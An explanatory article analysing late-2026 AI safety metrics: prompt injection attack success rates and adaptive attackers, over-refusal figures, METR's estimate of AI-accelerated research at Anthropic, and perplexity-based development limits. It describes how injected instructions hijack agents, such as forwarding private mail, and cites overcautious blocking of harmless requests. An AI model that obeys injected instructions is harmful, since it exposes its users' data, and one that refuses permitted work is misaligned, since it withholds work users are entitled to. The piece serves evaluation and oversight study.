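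Estimates still differed in late November. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Epoch AI put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind, while Mozilla estimated the gap at three to six months. Artificial Analysis had also changed how it calculates its index. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 under the new method and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. These scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones, so Fable 5's 64.9 in June does not show that Anthropic's models had stopped improving, and V4 Pro's 52 in April does not put it ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

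## How often attacks succeed: prompt injection results in safety reports

In September 2026 OpenAI reported in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* that the model had resisted 99.79% of the prompt injection attacks in an internal test. It also reported that attackers who had 15 tries got past the model 8.5% of the time in a test by Gray Swan, an AI security company.

Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page. If the attack succeeds, the agent follows the hidden instructions as if its user had given them. For example, an agent asked to summarise an inbox might forward private messages to a stranger. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of attack scenarios, in which an attacker gets a model to do something it should not.

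OpenAI also tests direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions. Astra resisted 99.99% of these attempts. Indirect attacks are usually harder to resist. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern for Astra's predecessor.

### The figures from autumn 2026

The table gives every result as an attack success rate, so lower is better. OpenAI reported the fifth row as 99.79% resistance, which is equivalent to a 0.21% attack success rate.

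| Model and test | Attacks | Filters against injection | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, Gray Swan benchmark | fixed | off | 0.1% in 1 try, 0.7% in 10, 1.0% in 15 |
| GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan benchmark | fixed | "safeguards-enabled" | 8.5% in 15 tries |
| Gemini 4 Argon, Gray Swan benchmark | fixed | – | 0.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, Gray Swan benchmark | fixed | – | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's own test | automated attacker | – | 0.21% per query |
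| Fable 5.1, coding | attacker trained on the test scenarios | off | 56.87% of attempts, 38 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, coding | attacker trained on the test scenarios | on | 12.80% of attempts, 36 of 40 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, web browsing | developed against an older Claude | off | 2.64% of attempts, 10 of 110 scenarios |
| Fable 5.1, web browsing | developed against an older Claude | on | 0 of 110 scenarios |

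The first two rows are the most comparable. Gray Swan built the benchmark with the UK's AISI, CAISI and several developers, using attacks from its public competitions. It kept about 1,800 attacks that had worked across several models. Anthropic and OpenAI both report the chance of at least one success in 15 tries, on almost the same set of attacks, so it is fair to conclude that Fable 5.1 resisted them better than Astra did.

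Only five attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate of a single try is roughly 0.02% to 0.16%. Even at the top of that range, the chance of at least one success in 15 tries would be only about 2.4%, well below Astra's 8.5%. The weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered in place of Fable 5.1 in 23% of the runs, but the attacks succeeded about equally often against both models.

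Google's figures are harder to compare. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026) reports Argon's 0.7% rate without saying how many tries it covers, and Punto Informatico's *Gemini 4 Argon* describes it only as a share of "cases". If 0.7% is the rate for one try, Argon was about seven times as vulnerable as Fable 5.1. If it is the rate for 10 tries, the two models were equally vulnerable, and if it is for 15, Argon was slightly less vulnerable.

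Carbon's score of zero also does not prove that it was the most resistant model. If Google ran each of about 1,800 attacks once and none succeeded, the true success rate could still be as high as 0.17% per try, or about a 2.5% chance of at least one success in 15 tries. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger thezvi called Argon's resistance to prompt injection world class, but complained that Google's 217-page safety report often gave scores without enough information to interpret them.

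The other rows cannot be ranked against each other because the attackers and scenarios differ. VentureBeat made this point about two earlier results. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a robustness score of 0.963, while Anthropic reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded 31.5% of the time. OpenAI's score covered known attacks in one setting, and Anthropic's rate covered 129 browser environments and an attacker that adapted to the model's behaviour.

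Reporting resistance instead of attack success also makes large changes look small. GPT-5.4 had scored 0.998 on OpenAI's scale, so the fall to 0.963 meant that about 18 times as many attacks succeeded. Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol, from 96.23% to 99.79%, meant that successful attacks fell by a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the attack success rate was 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% for Astra, a reduction by a factor of about three.

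### From one try to many

If each attack on a model has a 2% chance of success and the tries are independent, an attacker with 100 tries succeeds at least once about 87% of the time, because the chance that all 100 fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If attacks on a second model always succeed in 5% of scenarios and never succeed in the rest, its attack success rate is 5% after one try or a hundred. The second model therefore looks worse than the first in a single-try test but far better in a hundred-try test.

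More generally, if the chance of success in scenario i is pᵢ, the rate after k independent tries is the average over all scenarios of

1 − (1 − pᵢ)^k

This is the same calculation as pass@k, with a successful attack counted as a pass. The single-try rate is the average of the pᵢ. If that average is 2%, the rate after 100 tries can be anywhere from 2%, if attacks always work in a few scenarios and never in the rest, to 87%, if every scenario is equally vulnerable. Readers therefore cannot convert a single-try rate into a many-try rate without the results for each scenario. An attacker who learns from failures may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

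In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, CAISI's predecessor, measured the effect of repeating attacks on agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When it repeated each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. The table compares this with later measurements, and its last column shows the result expected if every scenario had been equally vulnerable.

| Model and test | One try | Many tries | If all scenarios were equally vulnerable |
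|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, agent hijacking | 57% | 80% in 25 | nearly 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | nearly 100% |
| Fable 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.6% | 6.5% in 15 | about 9% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, older attacker | 9.3% | 78% in 200 | nearly 100% |
| Fable 5.1, computer use | 0.07% | 14% in 200 | 13% |

In the first four rows, repetition helped the attacker less than the even-risk calculation predicts, because in some scenarios every attempt failed. The last row comes from two successes in 2,800 attempts, in two different scenarios. Anthropic could truthfully have reported that attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in either 0.07% of attempts or 14% of scenarios.

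VentureBeat, which reported the Opus 4.6 figures, also noted that the model resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment, so the success rate on one kind of task is weak evidence of the rate on another. In computer use, the share of scenarios with at least one successful attack fell from 78.6% for Opus 4.6 to 14% for Fable 5.1. If the tests are similar enough to compare, computer use has become much safer for Anthropic's models.

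The relevant success rate depends on the attacker. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, where the sender gets one try at each agent. At 0.1% per try, one agent in the thousand would be hijacked on average. Someone who wants a particular company's data may be able to keep trying, in which case the success rate over many tries is more relevant. Anthropic argues that 200 tries is generous to the attacker because repeated attempts are more likely to be noticed.

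### Fixed attacks and attackers that adapt

A fixed set of attacks is easy to repeat, but it becomes less informative as developers learn to defend against it. While working on defences for Gemini 2.5, Google found that several basic methods worked well against simple attacks but less well against adaptive ones, according to SecurityBrief. The US AI Safety Institute had found a similar gap in its January 2025 tests, where new attacks raised the success rate from 11% to 81%.

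The choice of models to test can also bias a fixed benchmark. Attackers in Gray Swan's competitions tailor their attacks to the models used there, so those models tend to do worse on the resulting benchmark than other models do. Anthropic therefore leaves the targeted models out of its comparison. OpenAI has a similar problem with its fixed set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model help with harmful requests. Attacker programs generated these prompts to defeat earlier GPT models, and OpenAI warns that this partly explains those models' low scores.

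Anthropic also uses Shade, a Gray Swan tool that learns from its interactions with a model. Gray Swan trains it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against the new model. In 2026 Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The figures below are the share of attempts that succeeded against models that reason before answering.

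| Model | Older attacker | Newer attacker | Newer attacker, filters on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.7% | 90.9% | 18.2% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 56.9% | 12.8% |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 86.9% | 34.1% |

Opus 5 was more than three times as resistant as Fable 5.1 to the older attacker, but it was the most vulnerable model in the table to the newer, stronger one. Someone choosing between the two models using only the older attacker's results would therefore have picked the one that did worse against the stronger attacker.

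The attacker in these tests practised on the test scenarios, whereas a real one seldom knows exactly what the target agent is doing, so the high rates do not mean that more than half of real attacks on Fable 5.1 would succeed. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a Google test that makes each attack as strong as possible, then measures it on varied conversation histories the attacker has not seen. Google's test is closer to an ordinary attack, though Shade is the better stress test.

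Results for the same model can also change between reports. Digital Applied (2026) cites Anthropic's June report on Fable 5 for the success rates of coding attacks, which were 0.41% for Fable 5 and 2.09% for Opus 4.8. In September Anthropic reported 9.70% for Fable 5. By then the test included the fallback to Opus 4.8, which answered 99% of the requests that received a valid response. But Opus 4.8's June rate was also well below 9.70%, so the fallback cannot explain the whole increase unless the attacks or settings also changed.

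### Safeguards on or off

Anthropic's filters, which it calls probes, inspect what an agent reads and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Against the newer Shade attacker, they cut the share of successful attempts on Fable 5.1 from 56.87% to 12.80%, but the number of scenarios where at least one of 200 attempts succeeded fell only from 38 to 36 out of 40.

Another safeguard, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier, made the service more vulnerable to prompt injection. The classifier, which is meant to stop people from misusing the model for hacking, sent about 64% of requests in this test to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded only through Opus 4.8's answers, with no successes among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. Anthropic says it is working on how the classifiers interact.

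The 56.87% is a fair attack success rate for the service without injection filters, but nobody can calculate Fable 5.1's own rate from it. The classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and the attacks it diverted may have been the more dangerous ones, so the results don't show that the model alone has a rate of 0%.

Whether to test with the filters on depends on who will use the result. In the browsing test, Anthropic ran Claude Cowork, its product for office work, with and without "auto mode", which combines the filters with a check on the agent's actions. Attacks succeeded in 2.64% of attempts without auto mode and in none with it. Claude Cowork always runs the filters, so none of its users have the setup that produced the 2.64% rate. The unfiltered rate is more relevant to a company that builds its own agent on the model, because that agent may not have the same protections.

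Testing only the model can leave out the defences around it. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes classifiers that scan incoming material, fixed rules on which links an agent may open, and a separate agent that asks the user to confirm important actions. One of these defences might still stop an attack that fools the model. The document gives no attack success rate for the combined system.

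### CAISI's 2025 comparison of DeepSeek with American models

In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents running on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks. When CAISI made openly harmful requests using a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of them and the American models with 8%.

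The factor of 12 could mean rates of 1% and 12% or rates of 8% and 96%, so it does not show how vulnerable either group was. The ratio also depends on the number of tries. If the rates were 1% and 12% per independent try, 25 tries would raise them to 22% and 96%, and the ratio would fall to just over four. The jailbreak result is easier to interpret because NIST announced both percentages.

CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable models on its own servers, without any filters that DeepSeek's app might add, but had to reach the closed American models through their developers' services. Safeguards outside the models may therefore have improved some of the American results. Anyone can download R1-0528 and run it without filters, so the setup was realistic for companies that do this, but it was less suitable for judging DeepSeek's own app. The cleanest comparison would be with American models that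 people can also download, and CAISI included one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, in its wider evaluation.

The test used a common jailbreak, which is a fixed attack. American developers may have trained their models to resist that particular technique, so the gap could be smaller against a new one. A difference as large as 94% to 8% probably would not disappear, but the test did not measure how the models would fare against an attacker that adapts. The announcement also did not report how often the models refused harmless requests, so it is unclear how much the American models' caution inconvenienced their users.

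### Refusals of harmless requests

Testers also measure over-refusal, the share of acceptable requests that a model declines, because a model that refuses everything would have a perfect record on harmful requests. Anthropic's test of Claude Code has 61 malicious requests and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for weaknesses. Anthropic ran each request 10 times.

| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests completed |
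|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |
| Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |

Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 score equally well in the first column, but the second shows that Sonnet 5 failed on about three times as many permitted requests (3.1% compared with 1.0%). Some of Sonnet 5's gain in strictness came with more failures of this kind. At launch, Anthropic reported that Sonnet 5 refused malicious coding requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refused more.

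The second column matters more when malicious requests are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 security requests were malicious, these figures imply that Sonnet 5 would refuse about 7 more malicious requests than Opus 5 and fail about 2,800 more permitted ones. That could be worthwhile if the 7 were dangerous enough, but a reader who saw only the refusal rates could not judge. For malicious computer use, Anthropic gives refusal rates of 85.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 93.75% for Opus 5 but no matching figure for harmless tasks, so it is unclear whether Opus 5 was better at recognising harm or just more cautious.

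The Claude Code test also leaves out the classifiers that block requests to Fable, the public version of Mythos. Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, reports in *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* that the filter passed its question "What is protein?" to a weaker model during Fable 5's first week. Fable 5 answered normally a few days later. Public users therefore face more over-refusal than the model's own 98% or 99% completion rate suggests.

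Anthropic has since loosened the filters. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and that Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. The percentage does not show how common blocks were before, or how many of the remaining blocks stop harmless work. A fall from 10% of requests to 4.5% would matter much more to users than a fall from 0.1% to 0.045%.

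An agent can also resist prompt injection by doing nothing. The security vendor Reco gave Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 nearly identical safety scores, but Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 more often pointed out the injected instruction and explained why it would not follow it. Both responses count as successful defences, although an empty one leaves the user without an explanation or a finished task. A test could distinguish the two kinds of response by reporting how often the agent completes the user's original task while under attack.

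OpenAI plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on both. That is stronger evidence of progress than either result alone, because a model cannot improve on both simply by refusing more. Reporting both became more important with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI adjusted the new models' refusal boundaries after finding that the models resisted jailbreaks less well. If OpenAI made the boundaries stricter, some of the recovered resistance may have come from refusing harmless requests.

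## Which measure should trigger safety limits: research speed-up and perplexity

Developers' safety policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds depends on how much AI speeds up the company's own AI research. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, Anthropic wrote that its internal measures did not show "a sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration" in the pace of development. Six weeks later, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

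As AI research speeds up, people have less time to test each model before a stronger one arrives. The extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic and OpenAI both want limits that take effect before that happens, but they disagree about what to measure.

### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute and staff surveys. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3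 or 3.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined index. METR divided the index's growth rate since October 2025 by its earlier growth rate. The table draws on thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, which quotes METR at length, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

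| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 (roughly 1.3 to 3) |

The measured speed-up depends on the earlier rate used for comparison. If the index rose 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 points a year afterwards, progress became 1.9 times as fast. If the earlier rate was 13 points, it became only about 1.5 times as fast. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR acknowledged that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

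METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. The scores for Anthropic's older models may have been too low, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. If the older scores were too low, the true speed-up is smaller than 1.9.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 comes from models that outsiders cannot use. The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. With public models alone, thezvi notes, one could still argue that Claude Mythos was a single jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same. Including unreleased models suits a safety threshold because Anthropic's researchers can use a new model before customers can.

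METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

Readers have to take much of this on trust. METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the removed evidence. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster. The argument is reasonable for research methods, but it also suits a company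 with commercial secrets to protect, as McCandlish acknowledged.

### Hours saved, output and progress

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model said, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That is far more than a doubling, but of a different quantity. The time AI saves on a task, a researcher's output and the rate at which models improve are all separate measures.

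Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week writing code, and AI makes that part 12 times as fast. The coding now takes 1.7 hours, so the same week's work takes 21.7 hours and the researcher can do about 1.8 times as much. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, output could only double, because the other 20 hours of work would remain.

Model improvement may rise by less than output, because researchers also need computing power for experiments. A simple economic model is

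R = L^a × C^(1−a)

where R is the rate of progress, L is the researchers' output, C is the computing power for experiments and a is the weight of the researchers' output. If a is 0.5 and C stays the same, 1.8 times the output gives about 1.4 times the progress. A 12-fold speed-up in coding has become a 1.4-fold speed-up in AI development.

Under the same formula, the staff's answers could be compatible with METR's estimate. If their output really had risen 12-fold, an *a* of about 0.26 would make progress 1.9 times as fast. But METR considered the answers very weak evidence. They came from informal Slack polls that took little effort to answer, and individual gains do not add up to an equal gain for the company.

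Counting code has similar problems. Kwa, a METR researcher, argues that when other work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can increase the total amount of code only up to a limit. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions in his model. Useful research also may not grow in proportion to the amount of code, since a team may test weaker ideas when code is easier to produce.

Anthropic also publishes the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) puts this share at 26% since August and reports that Claude takes part in more than 90% of the work. The share does not measure how fast the research is moving. If Claude led every project but worked no faster than the people it replaced, the share would be 100% and the pace would be unchanged, although people would have much less control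 over the research.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) summarises the threshold in Anthropic's policy as two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. It must also be plausible that automating the research caused this speed-up, rather than more computing power or other inputs. Cotra thinks both conditions hold, based on her reading of the policy and METR's public report. She was giving her own opinion and did not work on the assessment or see the redacted material.

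Her reading is reasonable, but METR's estimate does not match the first condition exactly. METR compared recent progress with the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had sustained a faster rate earlier, the policy would require comparing recent progress with that rate instead, and the ratio would be lower. METR's estimate also concerns well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. However, the word "expect" makes the condition easier to meet, because a company at 1.9 and still accelerating should expect to reach 2 soon.

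The second condition also has two possible readings. Under Cotra's summary, the total speed-up must reach 2 and AI must be a plausible cause. Anthropic's phrase "AI-attributable 2× acceleration" could mean that AI alone must double the pace. If AI caused 80% of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it added 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 to the original pace, so AI alone made progress 1.72 times as fast. At the same 80% share, the total would have to reach 2.25 to meet this stricter reading, which is also within METR's range.

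Anthropic's position changed during the autumn. In September it reported no sustained doubling and said that external testing was consistent with this. METR (2026) stated that its pre-release testing of Opus 5.5 was not intended to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. By early November, Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. McCandlish then said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy. Neither Anthropic nor McCandlish conceded in these statements that the company had crossed the threshold.

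METR also reviewed the models Anthropic had on 15 July in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An early warning threshold can matter even when the current danger is low, because it is meant to give people time to prepare.

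### Which side has to prove its case

Suppose a safety policy requires extra safeguards once AI doubles the pace of research. The policy also needs a rule for unclear evidence. A developer can treat the threshold as crossed only if there is proof that it has been, or treat it as crossed unless there is proof that it hasn't. METR's estimate of 1.9 has an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, which includes 2, so the threshold would count as crossed only under the second rule.

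| Rule | Requirement for adding safeguards | Result for 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed only with proof | the whole interval is above 2 | no safeguards |
| Decide by the best estimate | the estimate is at least 2 | no safeguards, by a small margin |
| Crossed unless disproved | any of the interval is at or above 2 | safeguards |

If future intervals have the same proportions, the first rule requires safeguards only when the estimate passes about 2.5, while the last requires them from about 1.4. Anthropic's 1.7 and METR's 1.9 both fall between those figures, where the choice of default determines whether safeguards are required. That choice therefore matters more than the dispute over whether to count unreleased models.

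Requiring proof of danger means a developer does not have to pay for safeguards or accept a delay because of a noisy measurement. But it rewards poor measurement, because a wider interval makes proof harder. It also leaves outsiders in a weak position when the developer holds the evidence and can redact it. The opposite default gives the developer a reason to measure well and share results. But if no test is good enough to rule out the danger, the safeguards stay on regardless of what the model can do. That may be acceptable for monitoring, which is fairly cheap, but it is much harder to accept for a halt to development.

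In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the threshold had not been crossed. The report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Under the rule that a threshold counts as crossed unless disproved, this lack of support would be enough to trigger the safeguards, even without proof that the conclusion was false.

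OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached this level but could not rule it out. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out that the policy requires safeguards at that level against misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards and had therefore broken SB 53, a California law that requires large AI developers to follow their published safety policies.

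OpenAI replied that the wording of its policy was ambiguous. It interpreted the policy as requiring the extra safeguards only when a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in proxy tests, that its internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with the law. It also acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy.

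| | The Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the safeguards | High cybersecurity capability | High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy |
| Status of GPT-5.3-Codex | treated as High | treated as High, autonomy not shown |
| Safeguards against misalignment | required | not required |

OpenAI assumed the worst about the model's cybersecurity capability because it could not rule it out, but it did not do the same for autonomy, where it also lacked a definitive test. If it had used the cautious default for both, the model might have needed the safeguards even on OpenAI's own reading. The autonomy condition makes some sense, since a model that cannot work alone for long has less opportunity to carry out an attack. But a developer that interprets an unclear clause when it is ready to release a model has an incentive to choose the lenient reading,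 so it should clarify the clause and choose the default before it has a result.

### OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This measure avoids the question of what caused the progress. On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on a series of limits, and suggested using perplexity to set them.

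OpenAI measures perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a large body of text. The test uses text that the model has not seen. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p)

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and the sum runs over all N tokens. If the model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64. The formula takes the cube root and turns it upside down, which gives a perplexity of 4. The model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

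OpenAI reports the logarithm of perplexity, or the loss. In this example, it is log 4, about 1.39. Lower is better on both scales. The table shows the values Pachocki gives and the perplexities calculated from them.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Abilities Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 | fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 | useful step-by-step reasoning |
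| A later model | about 0.76 | 2.1 | groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next range | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | unknown |

Pachocki chooses perplexity mainly because it has remained useful for years, whereas developers have to replace benchmarks as they become too easy. He believes that new abilities emerge mainly as models get better at prediction, so perplexity could give warning of abilities that nobody is testing for yet. Perplexity also works the same way whether people or AI systems do the research. He proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would cross only after reaching a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

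If he is right, recent progress makes the timing urgent. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the older pace and less than five months at the new one.

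Perplexity falling seven times as fast does not mean that capabilities are growing seven times as fast. Text contains some unpredictability that no model can remove, which sets a floor on perplexity, but nobody knows where that floor is. Pachocki expects small improvements near it to matter more than equal ones further away. He also attributes most of OpenAI's acceleration to long-term investment in research and computing power, and a smaller part to AI. METR, by contrast, estimates that AI probably caused most of Anthropic's speed-up. A perplexity limit would apply in both cases, while a threshold like Anthropic's requires a judgement about what caused the speed-up.

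### Why raw perplexities are not comparable

Perplexity is an average per token, and developers use different tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens). Suppose two models each assign the same 12-byte text a total probability of 1/64. Model A's tokenizer cuts the text into three tokens, and Model B's cuts it into six.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 3 | 6 |
| Probability of the whole text | 1/64 | 1/64 |
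| Perplexity | 4 | 2 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| Bits per byte | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The models predict the text equally well, but B's log-perplexity is half of A's because it spreads the same uncertainty over twice as many tokens. Bits per byte removes this effect by dividing by the length of the text in bytes, B, which does not depend on the tokenizer:

bits per byte = −(1/B) Σ log₂ p

Both models need 6 bits for 12 bytes, or 0.5 bits per byte.

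The problem could also affect OpenAI's own chart. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer produced 5% fewer tokens from the same text, the figure for a model that predicted equally well would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. Real progress between the two models could therefore be larger than the chart shows.

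Bits per byte does not help when the test texts differ, since some texts are easier to predict than others. OpenAI tests its models on a fixed sample of its own code, which may resemble code that OpenAI trains on but other companies do not have. Microsoft avoided differences in both text and tokenizer by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's sample with OpenAI's tokenizer. The model scored 0.819, which Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said was in the same range as the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Suleyman suggested bits per byte for future comparisons and said that developers would need test texts other than OpenAI's sample, because Microsoft's access to it was a special case.

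An independent tester could run such a comparison on secret, newly written text. The tester would need access to each developer's pretrained model, and the text would have to cover more than code. Even then, a model trained mostly on code might do worse on ordinary prose without being less capable at research.

### Kaplan's reply for Anthropic

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) called loss an excellent research tool but objected to basing a limit on it. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) explains that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because Anthropic measures loss on different data and in different units.

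Kaplan first objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model gets rewards for completing tasks well. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports his figures for OpenAI's models, with scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
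| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. In Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet likewise had nearly equal losses, but their capability scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

These examples are strong evidence against using perplexity alone, but weaker evidence against Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements. Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem step by step before answering. The examples also come from a period when OpenAI's loss hardly improved and reasoning brought most of the gains. Since early 2026 the loss has been falling quickly again, so perplexity may now capture more of the progress, though it still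 misses gains from later training.

His second objection is that developers could easily game the measure if a limit depended on it. They could choose a tokenizer with longer tokens, which raises the loss per token without making the model weaker. Measuring loss in bits per byte would prevent that. But developers could also keep text like the test sample out of the training data, or move some training into a later stage that the limit did not cover. Pachocki himself acknowledges that the boundary between stages can blur.

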